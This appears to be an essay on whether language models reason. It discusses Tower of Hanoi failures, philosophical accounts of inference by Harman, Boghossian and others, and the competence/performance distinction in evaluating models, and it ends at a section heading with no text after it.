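# When to Say That a Language Model Reasons: Failures on Long Tasks and the Comparison with People

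## The question and the systems it concerns

Language models are computer systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce text, including answers to exam questions, mathematical proofs and working software. The best match experts on many written tests but fail at tasks that look easier, often ones that are hard only because they are long. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what these failures mean. Some conclude that the models do not reason, while others answer that they reason and make mistakes, as people do.

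The best-known case involves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it. To move a stack of n disks, the player moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The same procedure moves each smaller stack, down to a single disk. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 127 for seven and 32,767 for fifteen.

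Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle to several reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, listed the moves for five disks almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to about zero on large stacks. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked the same model and a few others for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, and reported very high accuracy. Lawsen ran few trials and called the test preliminary. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, likewise say that models can easily write code for tasks of this kind. So a model that makes mistakes when listing the 255 moves for eight disks can still write a few lines of code that print the 32,767 moves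 for fifteen.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning tests, includes a move-by-move record of one failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B, is given the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks and gets the first 22 moves right. At move 23 it tries to move the fifth disk, which is illegal. In the shortest solution the smallest disk moves on every odd turn, so it should have moved here. The output continues for about forty more moves and ends at move 63, the right total for six disks, with the statement that all the disks have arrived.

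### Two readings of the case

One reading is that the model does not reason. The recipe for the Tower of Hanoi is on Wikipedia and in many programming courses, so a system that has learned from such text can reproduce the program, or an explanation of it, without working anything out. A list of several hundred moves is harder to reproduce from memory, so the system has to carry out the procedure, and it cannot. On this view, the long list is therefore the better test.

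The other reading is that the model reasons imperfectly. It has the procedure and applies it correctly dozens of times, but each application has a small chance of error. One wrong move spoils the solution, so a solution with enough moves will almost certainly fail. Similarly, people who can explain long division still make mistakes when they do it.

These readings lead to different expectations. If the model does not reason, its success should depend on how familiar the problem is. It should fail when a puzzle has new names or an invented rule, even if the solution takes only five moves, and help with keeping track of the steps should make little difference. If it reasons imperfectly, its success should depend on how long the solution is. It should be able to solve a short unfamiliar puzzle, and a notepad, a checker or permission to work in stages should restore much of the accuracy it loses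 on long ones. A real system may reason about some material and merely recall other material.

An old result is consistent with the suspicion that models recall solutions. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) describes how Codex, an early model for writing code, found a program for the Tower of Hanoi although the prompt did not name the puzzle. Its output included a link to a Wikipedia page that contains a solution. When the researchers replaced "disks" in the variable names with something uninformative, Codex apparently could no longer solve the puzzle. A system that had worked out the answer from the rules should not depend on variable names. Still, Codex adapted the Wikipedia program, which represents the pegs differently, rather than simply copying it.

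Raju and Netrapalli ran almost the opposite test on models from 2025. They labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorized solution would be useless, and put an explicit rule for choosing each move into the prompt. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, following a curve they had derived by assuming that small errors build up over a long text. They take this as evidence that the collapse on long lists is not a failure of reasoning.

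Both camps can cite a result like this. Shojaee and colleagues also supplied the algorithm in one of their experiments, found that it did not help, and concluded that the models are poor at following logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli reply in effect that a model given the algorithm has no need to reason about the puzzle, so its errors must come from something else. That seems right, but if the task needed no reasoning, then getting the early moves right is not evidence of reasoning either. The disagreement is over whether carrying out a known procedure without error counts as reasoning, which is partly a matter of definition.

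Some positions fit neither reading neatly. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) grants that models comprehend a procedure, in the sense that a person who explains it well would be said to comprehend it, but holds that they "can perfectly explain principles they cannot reliably execute". It attributes this gap to constraints in how the models represent symbols and learn procedures, which makes the gap a permanent feature of their design rather than a series of occasional errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap between what models can say about other people's beliefs and what they do with that knowledge. It lists three possible causes: the model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may contain the right information without that information affecting its choice of action. Only the first would support the flat statement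 that the model does not reason.

The dispute is older than these puzzle experiments. In August 2023, *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discussed a paper by Konstantine Arkoudas, who had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 21 problems and judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". The blogger largely agreed, and added that any teacher has seen the same behaviour in students. An update to the post called that remark too narrow, since anyone who deals with people has seen this behaviour.

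### The systems

A language model is a neural network, a large web of numerical connections that training adjusts until the network does a task well. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the first task is to predict the next piece of text in a body of writing that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and human rankings of its responses, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

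Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system cannot reason because it only predicts words. The inference ignores the later training and mistakes the target that shaped the network for a full account of what the network does. Predicting the last line of a proof might well require something like following the proof. Pointing out the fallacy does not show that any given model does follow it, which is a question for experiments.

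The pieces of text are called tokens, and are usually whole words or parts of words from a fixed list. A model writes its answer one token at a time and adds each token to the text from which it predicts the next, so an early mistake becomes part of the text used to predict everything after it. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens. At that rate, a solution for seven disks takes about 1,300 tokens, and one for fifteen disks takes more than 300,000.

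A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, and its context window is the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes "context rot", a decline in the quality of a model's reasoning as its context grows, and notes that the usable window is often much smaller than the official one.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. According to Millière and Buckner, writing a trace lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. "Reasoning model" is the name of a product type, so calling a system a reasoning model leaves open whether it reasons.

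A tool is a program, such as a calculator, search engine or code interpreter, that a model can use by writing a request. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that passes on these requests, adds the results to the context, keeps notes and gives the model further turns. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as mediating between the model and its environment and structuring the model's planning.

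Without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to write every move in the opening case itself. With an interpreter, it could write its program and have the scaffold run it and output all 32,767 moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares a scaffold that keeps track of a game to the paper on which a person notes the position. Whether such help should count is open to argument, but anyone making a claim about reasoning has to specify whether it concerns the network alone or the network with its scaffold. On safety tests, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* similarly argues that nobody has substantiated the inference from a bare model's answers to the same model's behaviour inside a scaffold, though it concedes that its own evidence against that inference is preliminary.

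### Consciousness, understanding and general intelligence

Public argument about language models tends to run several questions together, and a failed puzzle then becomes evidence about all of them.

A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they find an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. They also see increasingly suggestive evidence that models can meet the less demanding standards for reasoning. These two claims are compatible, since a program that proves theorems makes valid inferences, yet few people think it feels anything.

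In this debate, the question of understanding is mostly whether a model that learned its words from text has any grasp of what they mean. Reasoning is possible without much of that grasp. Anyone told that all blickets are wugs and that Tom is a blicket can conclude that Tom is a wug without knowing what a wug is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged", since the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. This unevenness makes it harder to defend the claim that they have general intelligence, which depends on breadth. It is less of a problem for the claim that they reason, because a system can reason about algebra even if it reasons about little else.

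These separations are imperfect. Some philosophers hold that reasoning requires beliefs and a grasp of why the premises support the conclusion. On their view, anyone who denies that models have beliefs must also deny that they reason, however well they do on the disk puzzle.

### Why the answer matters in practice

Suppose a company wants a model to check contracts and has to guess how well it will do on ones it hasn't been tested on. If the model works by recall, its performance depends on how closely the new contracts resemble common ones, so two pages with a strange clause are riskier than two hundred routine pages. If the model reasons but sometimes makes mistakes, the two hundred pages are the greater worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unusual problems among the things current systems struggle with, which is a reason to check the strange clause carefully on either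 view.

For long unattended work, the answer affects which remedies are worth using. If a model fails because slips accumulate, a user can divide the job into parts, have a program check each part, and restart from the last good one. If the model lacks the ability, the checks will still catch errors, but another attempt is unlikely to produce the right step, so a person has to supply it. A checker would have stopped Qwen3-4B at move 23, but whether the model could then have gone on correctly depends on which reading is right.

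The answer also affects how to interpret what a model writes about its own work. In a replication of the Hanoi experiment that Lawsen cites, a model ended its list early, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen takes this more or less at face value, as a sign that the model knew the pattern and chose not to write it all out. A sceptic can answer that people's worked solutions often contain such sentences, so a system trained on them might produce one whether or not it could continue.

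Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that researchers have even obtained better performance by training models on invalid or nonsensical traces. An engineer who checks a model's answer by reading its trace therefore needs separate evidence that the trace's validity is related to the answer's correctness.

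## What counts as reasoning

Whether the models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments reason depends partly on what "reason" means, and definitions vary widely. Some philosophers require a reasoner to have beliefs, while some computer scientists require only a procedure that a pocket calculator could carry out. A definition can sound sensible and still lead to odd conclusions about particular cases, so it helps to have a few cases to test it on.

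In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Suppose programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, even to a logic puzzle, yet Block held that it has the intelligence of a toaster. Nobody could build the machine, since it would have to store more conversations than the universe has particles. But Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence consists entirely in producing the right responses.

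The other cases are ordinary. A pocket calculator divides 952 by 7. A student does the same division by following the steps his teacher showed him, with no idea why they work. A doctor looks at a patient's rash and immediately recognizes shingles.

### Beliefs and what supports them

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman described reasoning as a reasoned change in view, in which a person starts with certain beliefs and intentions and adds some or gives some up. Harman insisted that this is different from logic. "It rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" together imply that the streets are wet, but it doesn't follow that someone who believes the first two claims should believe the third. If she looks out and sees dry streets, she should give up one of the premises. She also shouldn't draw every conclusion that follows from her beliefs, since most are trivial and would clutter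 her mind.

To reason in Harman's sense, a model would need states that function as beliefs. These states would have to represent how things are, last at least as long as the problem, and change in response to one another. The text in the model's context and patterns of activity inside the network are both candidates. A sceptic will say that a sentence in a trace is only text and does not function as a belief.

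One belief can also cause another without any reasoning. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian gives the example of a depressed man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. He has not inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian explains that the man does not regard the first as supporting the second. He calls the resulting requirement the taking condition, which says that a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because she does.

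The trouble comes from a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle equal the same thing.

The Tortoise accepts premises (A) and (B), and Achilles wants him to accept (Z), that two sides of a triangle are equal. When the Tortoise asks why he should, Achilles answers that he must also accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but asks why he should then accept Z. Achilles offers (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z is true. Achilles keeps adding premises of this kind to his notebook, and the Tortoise never accepts Z.

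If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, it plays the same role as C. The thinker then needs another belief, that A, B and C together support Z, and so on. Boghossian therefore considers whether taking might consist in following a rule, such as one that permits moving from A and B to Z. But following a rule seems to involve recognising that it applies and acting accordingly, which looks like another inference. He is prepared to treat rule-following as basic, meaning that it is not explained by any further analysis. Others drop the taking condition and say that a reliable disposition to move from premises to conclusion because of what they mean is enough. That avoids the regress but makes it harder to say what the depressive is missing, since he has a reliable disposition too.

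A model that writes "since A and B, it follows that Z" in its reasoning trace is doing what Achilles does in Carroll's story when he writes C in his notebook. The sentence doesn't show whether A and B led the model to Z, and a model might reach Z because of A and B without writing such a sentence.

To meet the taking condition, a model would need an internal state that registers whether premises support a conclusion and that influences which conclusion the model draws. There is some evidence about the first requirement. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a network's internal activity, whether the reasoning in a solution was valid. When an invalid solution ended in the right answer, the internal signal tended to shift towards reflecting the answer's correctness as the model evaluated the solution. This suggests that models register whether the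 reasoning supports the conclusion, but that a correct answer can override this signal. However, the models were judging finished solutions, so the result is only indirect evidence about how they draw their own conclusions.

The lookup machine and the calculator don't reason on either account, because they have no beliefs. The student passes Harman's test, because he ends up with a new belief about 952 divided by 7. He probably passes Boghossian's too, because he takes the steps to support the answer. He does so only because his teacher told him that they do, but the condition does not require him to know why. Harman allows that people can reason without being aware of it, so on his account the doctor reasons if her knowledge of rashes led her to the diagnosis. But she may simply see shingles, as one sees a chair, without taking the rash to support the diagnosis, and then she would not meet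 Boghossian's condition. Critics make a similar point about small children. A toddler who finds no ball behind one cushion and looks behind the other seems to have inferred something, but she probably has no notion of support.

### Searching for a connection

Researchers who test language models usually want a definition of reasoning that does not mention beliefs. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define it as a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in a question to those in an answer.

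They separate this from two other ways of getting an answer right. Memorization means reproducing, almost exactly, a sequence of tokens the system has seen before, and it tends to fail when the wording changes. Their example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which no one can work out without having seen the name. Comprehension, in their sense, is a learned association that survives paraphrase but needs no series of steps. A system asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are can choose "populated areas" because the phrases are closely associated. They reserve "reasoning" for questions that neither method can answer, such as one about the hidden flaw in a study of early schooling, which requires the reader to try out several interpretations.

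Their formal statement runs as follows. The system begins with an input x and passes through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

At each step of a search, the system chooses the next operation, fₜ, based on the state it has just reached, sₜ₋₁. It stops at the first state for which a test, H(x, sₜ), equals 1, which means it has reached its goal. Both the next step and the stopping point therefore depend on intermediate results. A fixed recipe, such as "apply f₂, then f₁, then f₃", is not a search, however many steps it has.

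A language model sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so the number of successive steps in a single pass cannot grow with the problem. Writing intermediate steps removes this limit. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that, under idealised conditions, a model allowed t(n) written steps on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps. To reason in their sense, then, a model normally has to write a trace whose length and course depend on the problem. The trace must also contribute to the answer, but not every written step does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study of mathematics questions in which 30% to 60% of steps barely affected the answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning may be going on even when an observer cannot see the steps. They point out that the physicist Stephen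 Hawking reasoned as well after he lost his speech as before.

On this account, the doctor does not reason. Nwadike and colleagues follow a tradition that includes Descartes, who contrasted intuition with deduction, and Locke, who used "reasoning" for what the mind does when it cannot compare two ideas directly and has to look for intermediate ones. Immediate insight and much practised skill don't count as reasoning in this sense. They suggest that a system that has seen three mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next by something like muscle memory. People would then reason less about a type of problem as they get better at it, which is close to what they mean when they say they didn't have to think.

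A more serious difficulty is that the formal statement covers much more than the definition in words. A calculator that divides 952 by 7 by repeated subtraction has to check after each step whether to go on, so an intermediate result determines what it does next and when it stops. The same is true of the student's long division. Nwadike and colleagues list looking up a file on a computer as an example of search. Block's machine could store its conversations as a branching tree and follow the branch that matches each new sentence. It would then satisfy the formulas, although its answers are entirely memorized. The formulas leave out the requirement that the intermediate states be concepts linking the question to the answer. That requirement would exclude Block's machine, but it is much harder to check.

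The Tower of Hanoi is a similar case. A player who follows the standard procedure fits the formulas, because they choose each move according to where the disks are and stop when the stack is complete. But Raju and Netrapalli argued that a model with the procedure in its prompt has nothing left to reason about.

### Following rules exactly

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, remarked that the same theorem-proving program looks like search to someone interested in how it finds a proof and like reasoning to someone interested in whether each line follows from the last. In *Position*, which argues for a rule-based definition of reasoning, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) quote the remark to support the second perspective. They hold that search often helps reasoning but is neither necessary for it nor the same thing.

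Their worry is what they call reasoning zombies, systems that talk like reasoners but lack a valid process inside. In their definition, reasoning is the process of selecting and applying rules to prior beliefs and current evidence so as to update those beliefs in a principled way. "Belief" has a thin meaning here, and covers any output that the system keeps from an earlier step. More formally, the state of the system at step t consists of its beliefs Bₜ, its evidence Eₜ and its set of rules Rₜ. The system forms its next belief by applying one of the rules:

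Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where r belongs to Rₜ

Another type of rule can revise the rules themselves. A step is valid if and only if it results from applying a rule in the set to the contents of the state, and the system must execute the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". The step can be valid however the system picks the rule, even at random. Soundness also requires true premises.

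A neural network could qualify, since Lawrence and Maasch allow a system to learn its rules from data. It would have to apply those rules without exception, and its developers would have to show that it does, ideally with a proof.

The calculator easily meets Lawrence and Maasch's definition. They acknowledge that a program that answers "4" to every question does too. So does a simple statistical program that always prints the most common next word, which on their definition reasons validly about word frequencies even when the resulting sentence is false. Block's machine must also meet the definition, since it applies its one rule, find the match and print the next line, without error. Lawrence and Maasch respond that fitting the definition is not necessarily meaningful in itself, and that researchers have to specify the rules that matter for the task.

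Every working program executes some rule exactly, so whether it is a zombie depends on which rules the evaluator has in mind. When Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of the seven-disk puzzle, it broke the rules of the Tower of Hanoi but still followed the rule of computing the probabilities of the next token and printing one accordingly. The evaluator will obviously choose the rules of the puzzle. But then the first 22 moves are in doubt as well, because a mechanism that usually produces the right move applies those rules only "sometimes". A gentler reading of the definition, in which the model reasoned for 22 moves and then lapsed, is hard to reconcile with Lawrence and Maasch's insistence on exactness.

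Under the strict reading, misapplying a rule is a failure to reason rather than a case of reasoning imperfectly. A student who makes a mistake in one division out of fifty is therefore a zombie at division. Lawrence and Maasch say that they make no claims about natural intelligence, and their examples of where validity matters include medicine and policing, where a user might want a guarantee. They also accept that a zombie is good enough for some purposes. Their definition makes more sense as an engineering requirement than as an account of what people mean by "reasoning". *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), a set of slides for a machine learning conference, keeps the same theses but does not mention zombies in its title.

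### Is an imitation of reasoning enough?

The remaining dispute is over whether what the models do counts as reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, and Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, all accept that language models learned to produce reasoning-like text from human examples, that their words are not connected to experience of the world, and that they can fail when a problem changes in an unfamiliar way. Kempt and Lavie call the result a form of reasoning, while Floridi and colleagues call it an appearance of reasoning.

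Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and add that this ability can be purely behavioural. They think reasoning models meet this definition because the models write out steps, use what they have written, and correct some of their mistakes, as a person does when thinking a problem through. Their main argument is that children learn to reason largely by copying others, and adults use shortcuts that they could not justify, yet nobody concludes that these people are not reasoning. They therefore treat understanding as useful for reasoning but not necessary.

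Simulated reasoning may still be reasoning. A simulated addition gives a real sum, and if reasoning means getting from information to conclusions by suitable steps, a good enough simulation will do that too. John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but it is unclear that reasoning is like rain in this respect.

Block's machine is a bigger problem because it produces all the behaviour that Kempt and Lavie describe, including the corrections. They could exclude it by saying that the intellectual capacity belongs to its programmers, but then their definition would depend on where the behaviour comes from and would no longer be purely behavioural. They might also reply that no such machine will ever exist, so in practice success on problems nobody foresaw is good evidence of reasoning. I think that is about the most a behavioural account can claim, and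 it concerns evidence rather than what reasoning is.

Floridi and colleagues ask about abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. If the lawn is wet, perhaps it rained. Inference to the best explanation adds a comparison between possible explanations. If there are footprints by the window and the laptop is missing, a burglar may have come, or a friend may have borrowed the laptop and left by the window. The reasoner weighs these hypotheses by their simplicity, scope and fit with what she already knows, and tentatively accepts the best. To meet this standard, a model would have to generate rival explanations, test them against the evidence, and settle on one because it explains the evidence best.

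Floridi and colleagues illustrate the appearance of reasoning with a model's answer to why a car won't start on a cold morning. The answer mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then concludes that the battery is the most likely cause. They hold that the model did not weigh these causes. It has seen many such explanations, which people commonly end by picking one cause as the most likely. They compare the model's successes to those of a student who has studied many worked examples and can match a new problem to the pattern, but is lost when the format changes.

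The argument is weakest where it moves from how the model produces text to what the model cannot be doing. This looks like the redescription fallacy again, since computing the probability of each word might involve comparing explanations. There is also some risk that no result could count against the view, because Floridi and colleagues attribute good scores to familiar material in the training data and regard better answers from newer models as more convincing imitation. But the comparison with the student does yield a prediction, since a model that handles a new twist as well as people do would be hard to describe that way.

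They also stress that a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model predicts the word "fire". This difference may matter for explaining events in the world, but it matters less for the disk puzzle, because the prompt states all the rules. Nwadike and colleagues similarly reject the view that reasoning requires an internal model of the world. They argue that mathematics, logic and rule-based puzzles can be self-contained, and that requiring a world model confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

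### The verdicts compared

The table applies each account to the four cases. Several entries are interpretations, because most of these writers did not discuss the cases.

| Account | Lookup machine | Calculator | Student by rote | Doctor at a glance | Human thought it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harman: reasoned change in view | No | No | Yes | Yes, if other beliefs led to the diagnosis | Little |
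| Boghossian: taking condition | No | No | Yes, if he takes the steps to support the answer | Doubtful | Snap judgements, perhaps infants' inferences |
| Nwadike and colleagues: search | No in words, yes by the formulas | Yes by the formulas, for some operations | Yes, until it becomes automatic | No | Immediate insight and practised skill |
| Lawrence and Maasch: exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he never slips | Only if she applied an exact rule | Most fallible thought, if applied to people |
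| Kempt and Lavie: behaviour | Yes, if behaviour is enough | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Floridi and colleagues: best explanation | No | No | No | Yes, if she weighed other diagnoses | Rote work and second-hand explanations |

A definition of reasoning would be useless if it covered all human thought, including remembering, guessing and recognising things. Excluding some of it becomes a problem when someone applies a strict definition to models and a looser one to people. Most drivers who blame the battery on a cold morning are repeating what they have heard, so if the model's answer only appears to be reasoning, the same is often true of theirs. Floridi and colleagues can reply that a driver can go and test the battery. This distinguishes the driver from a model without tools, but much less from a model that can run its own tests.

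The accounts also differ on what a failure on a long puzzle could show. Under the strict version of Lawrence and Maasch's definition, a single illegal move shows that the system was not reasoning by the rules of the puzzle. For Nwadike and colleagues, an illegal move could come from a search that went wrong, and stronger evidence against reasoning would be that the model's steps stayed the same whatever position it had reached. For Boghossian, a list of moves is poor evidence either way, because a system can produce a correct list without taking any step to follow from another, and a person who takes every step to follow from the last can still lose her place.

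## When a failure shows that an ability is missing

Qwen3-4B made an illegal move on turn 23 of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. Getting from that fact to the conclusion that the model does not reason takes a further premise, which critics often leave unstated. Written out, the argument from failure runs:

1. The model failed at this task under these conditions.
2. A system with the ability to reason would have succeeded at this task under these conditions.
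3. Therefore, the model does not have the ability to reason.

The argument from a failure to a missing ability has two premises, that the model failed the task and that anything with the ability would have succeeded. The conclusion follows from them, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first is usually true, although a faulty scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong. The second is weaker, because people who can do long division still get some problems wrong.

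How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how often a system with the ability would fail too. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, gives:

odds that the ability is missing, after a failure = odds before × P(failure | ability missing) / P(failure | ability present)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system lacks an ability, and that a system without it would fail the task 95% of the time. If a system with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, one failure raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to 95%. If the task is so long that a system with the ability would fail 80% of the time, the same failure raises that probability only to about 54%. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that a system with the ability would almost never fail, and that claim needs a defence when the task is long.

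Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a more cautious version of the argument. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor begins to suspect that she cheated or memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model succeeds at some tasks but fails at others that need only the same ability, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and people should be less confident that the model has it. They point out that this holds only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having the ability. For example, models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit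 of perception rather than of thought.

The argument also depends on which ability is meant. If the ability is "listing 127 legal moves without a slip", premise 2 is true by definition, but the conclusion only restates the result. If the ability is reasoning in general, the conclusion is interesting, but premise 2 is doubtful. Grzankowski and colleagues call the choice of how finely to define an ability the specificity problem, and use belief as an example. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of the definition of belief, any system that lacks it has no beliefs, while under a very loose definition even a chess computer has them.

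### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on particular occasions. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance but not competence. A standard illustration is the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." Most people can't make sense of it at first, even though it uses the same rule as "The cat the dog chased ran away," which every English speaker understands easily, and only applies it twice instead of once. With a pencil, a reader can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. So linguists attribute the difficulty to memory and don't conclude that English speakers lack the rule.

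Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. Systems that approach human accuracy at a task also make mistakes that look nothing like human ones. Firestone asks how to tell whether such a difference reflects a deep disparity in underlying capacity or is superficial. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives two examples. A child may fail a test about another person's false belief because she does not understand the question's wording. A model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, may be unable to give its answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the correct ending than to the wrong one.

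Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge", which Chomsky used to define competence and which a sceptic may object already treats the machine as a person. Performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student who cheats performs well without it and an anxious one may perform badly despite having it. Researchers regularly warn that a model's good score may not reflect competence, but Millière and Rathkopf find that they rarely apply the same caution to a bad score.

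They call this mistake auxiliary oversight. It means assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence and so overlooking other factors that could have caused it. They divide these auxiliary factors into three types.

Task demands are what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. In a 2024 study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other skipped the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better with the second method. A model can therefore track agreement between subject and verb but make mistakes when asked to judge it explicitly.

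Computational bottlenecks limit how much processing a system can do before it answers. A student faces a similar limit when she can't solve a problem in her head but could solve it at once with pen and paper. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the user chooses, without writing anything. One test sentence describes someone who puts glow sticks into jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks".

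Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has learned a procedure that works, but another process in the network disrupts it. One example comes from networks trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). Nanda and colleagues found that a network could learn a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones because answers it had memorized earlier interfered. Its results improved once further training removed the memorized answers.

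### Can a claim of competence ever be refuted?

The obvious objection to blaming failures on test conditions is that it makes competence impossible to disprove. Nobody tests a system under ideal conditions, so a defender can always blame something else, such as the wording, the length of the task or the answer format. Dowsers, who claim to find underground water with a forked stick, can explain away any failed trial in the same way. Almost any system will also succeed with enough help. For example, a model can pass an exam it would otherwise fail if its prompt contains the answers.

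Millière and Rathkopf's definition of an auxiliary demand partly guards against excusing every failure this way. A factor counts only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For example, having to reply with the number 1 or 2 is independent of grammar, so it can count if it lowers performance on a grammar test. But a defender can't excuse a failed exam by saying that the test-taker didn't have the answers, because having them is part of knowing the subject.

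Someone who defends the model by blaming a failure on something other than a missing ability has to name that factor, so that a tester can remove it and see whether the model then succeeds. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" and the defender blames the way the word is split into tokens. The tester can put spaces between the letters so that the model receives them separately. If the model then counts correctly, the tokens were the obstacle. If it still miscounts, the defender has to withdraw that explanation.

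Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't supply "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. A model may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when asked about the parent. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. The obstacle is therefore the way training stores facts, and the original failure was poor evidence that the model doesn't grasp that the two statements are equivalent.

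The test is harder to apply when people disagree about what the ability includes. Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" and reported in 2023 that the models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, add that people also have to keep count, but can look back at the printed alphabet.

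An interpreter seems a fair form of help here, because it can count positions but the model still has to notice that the last letter moves two places. The case would be more convincing with a control in which a system known to be bad at analogies also gets the interpreter. If that system succeeds too, the interpreter supplied the missing ability, and the model's success doesn't show whether it is competent.

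If a model still fails after an obstacle is removed, that doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because another obstacle may remain. But each time this happens, the defender has fewer other explanations for the failure, and premise 2 becomes more plausible. If a model has clear instructions, room to work, a notepad and several attempts, and still makes illegal moves on short puzzles, the best remaining explanation is that it can't solve them.

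### The same rule with more and more names

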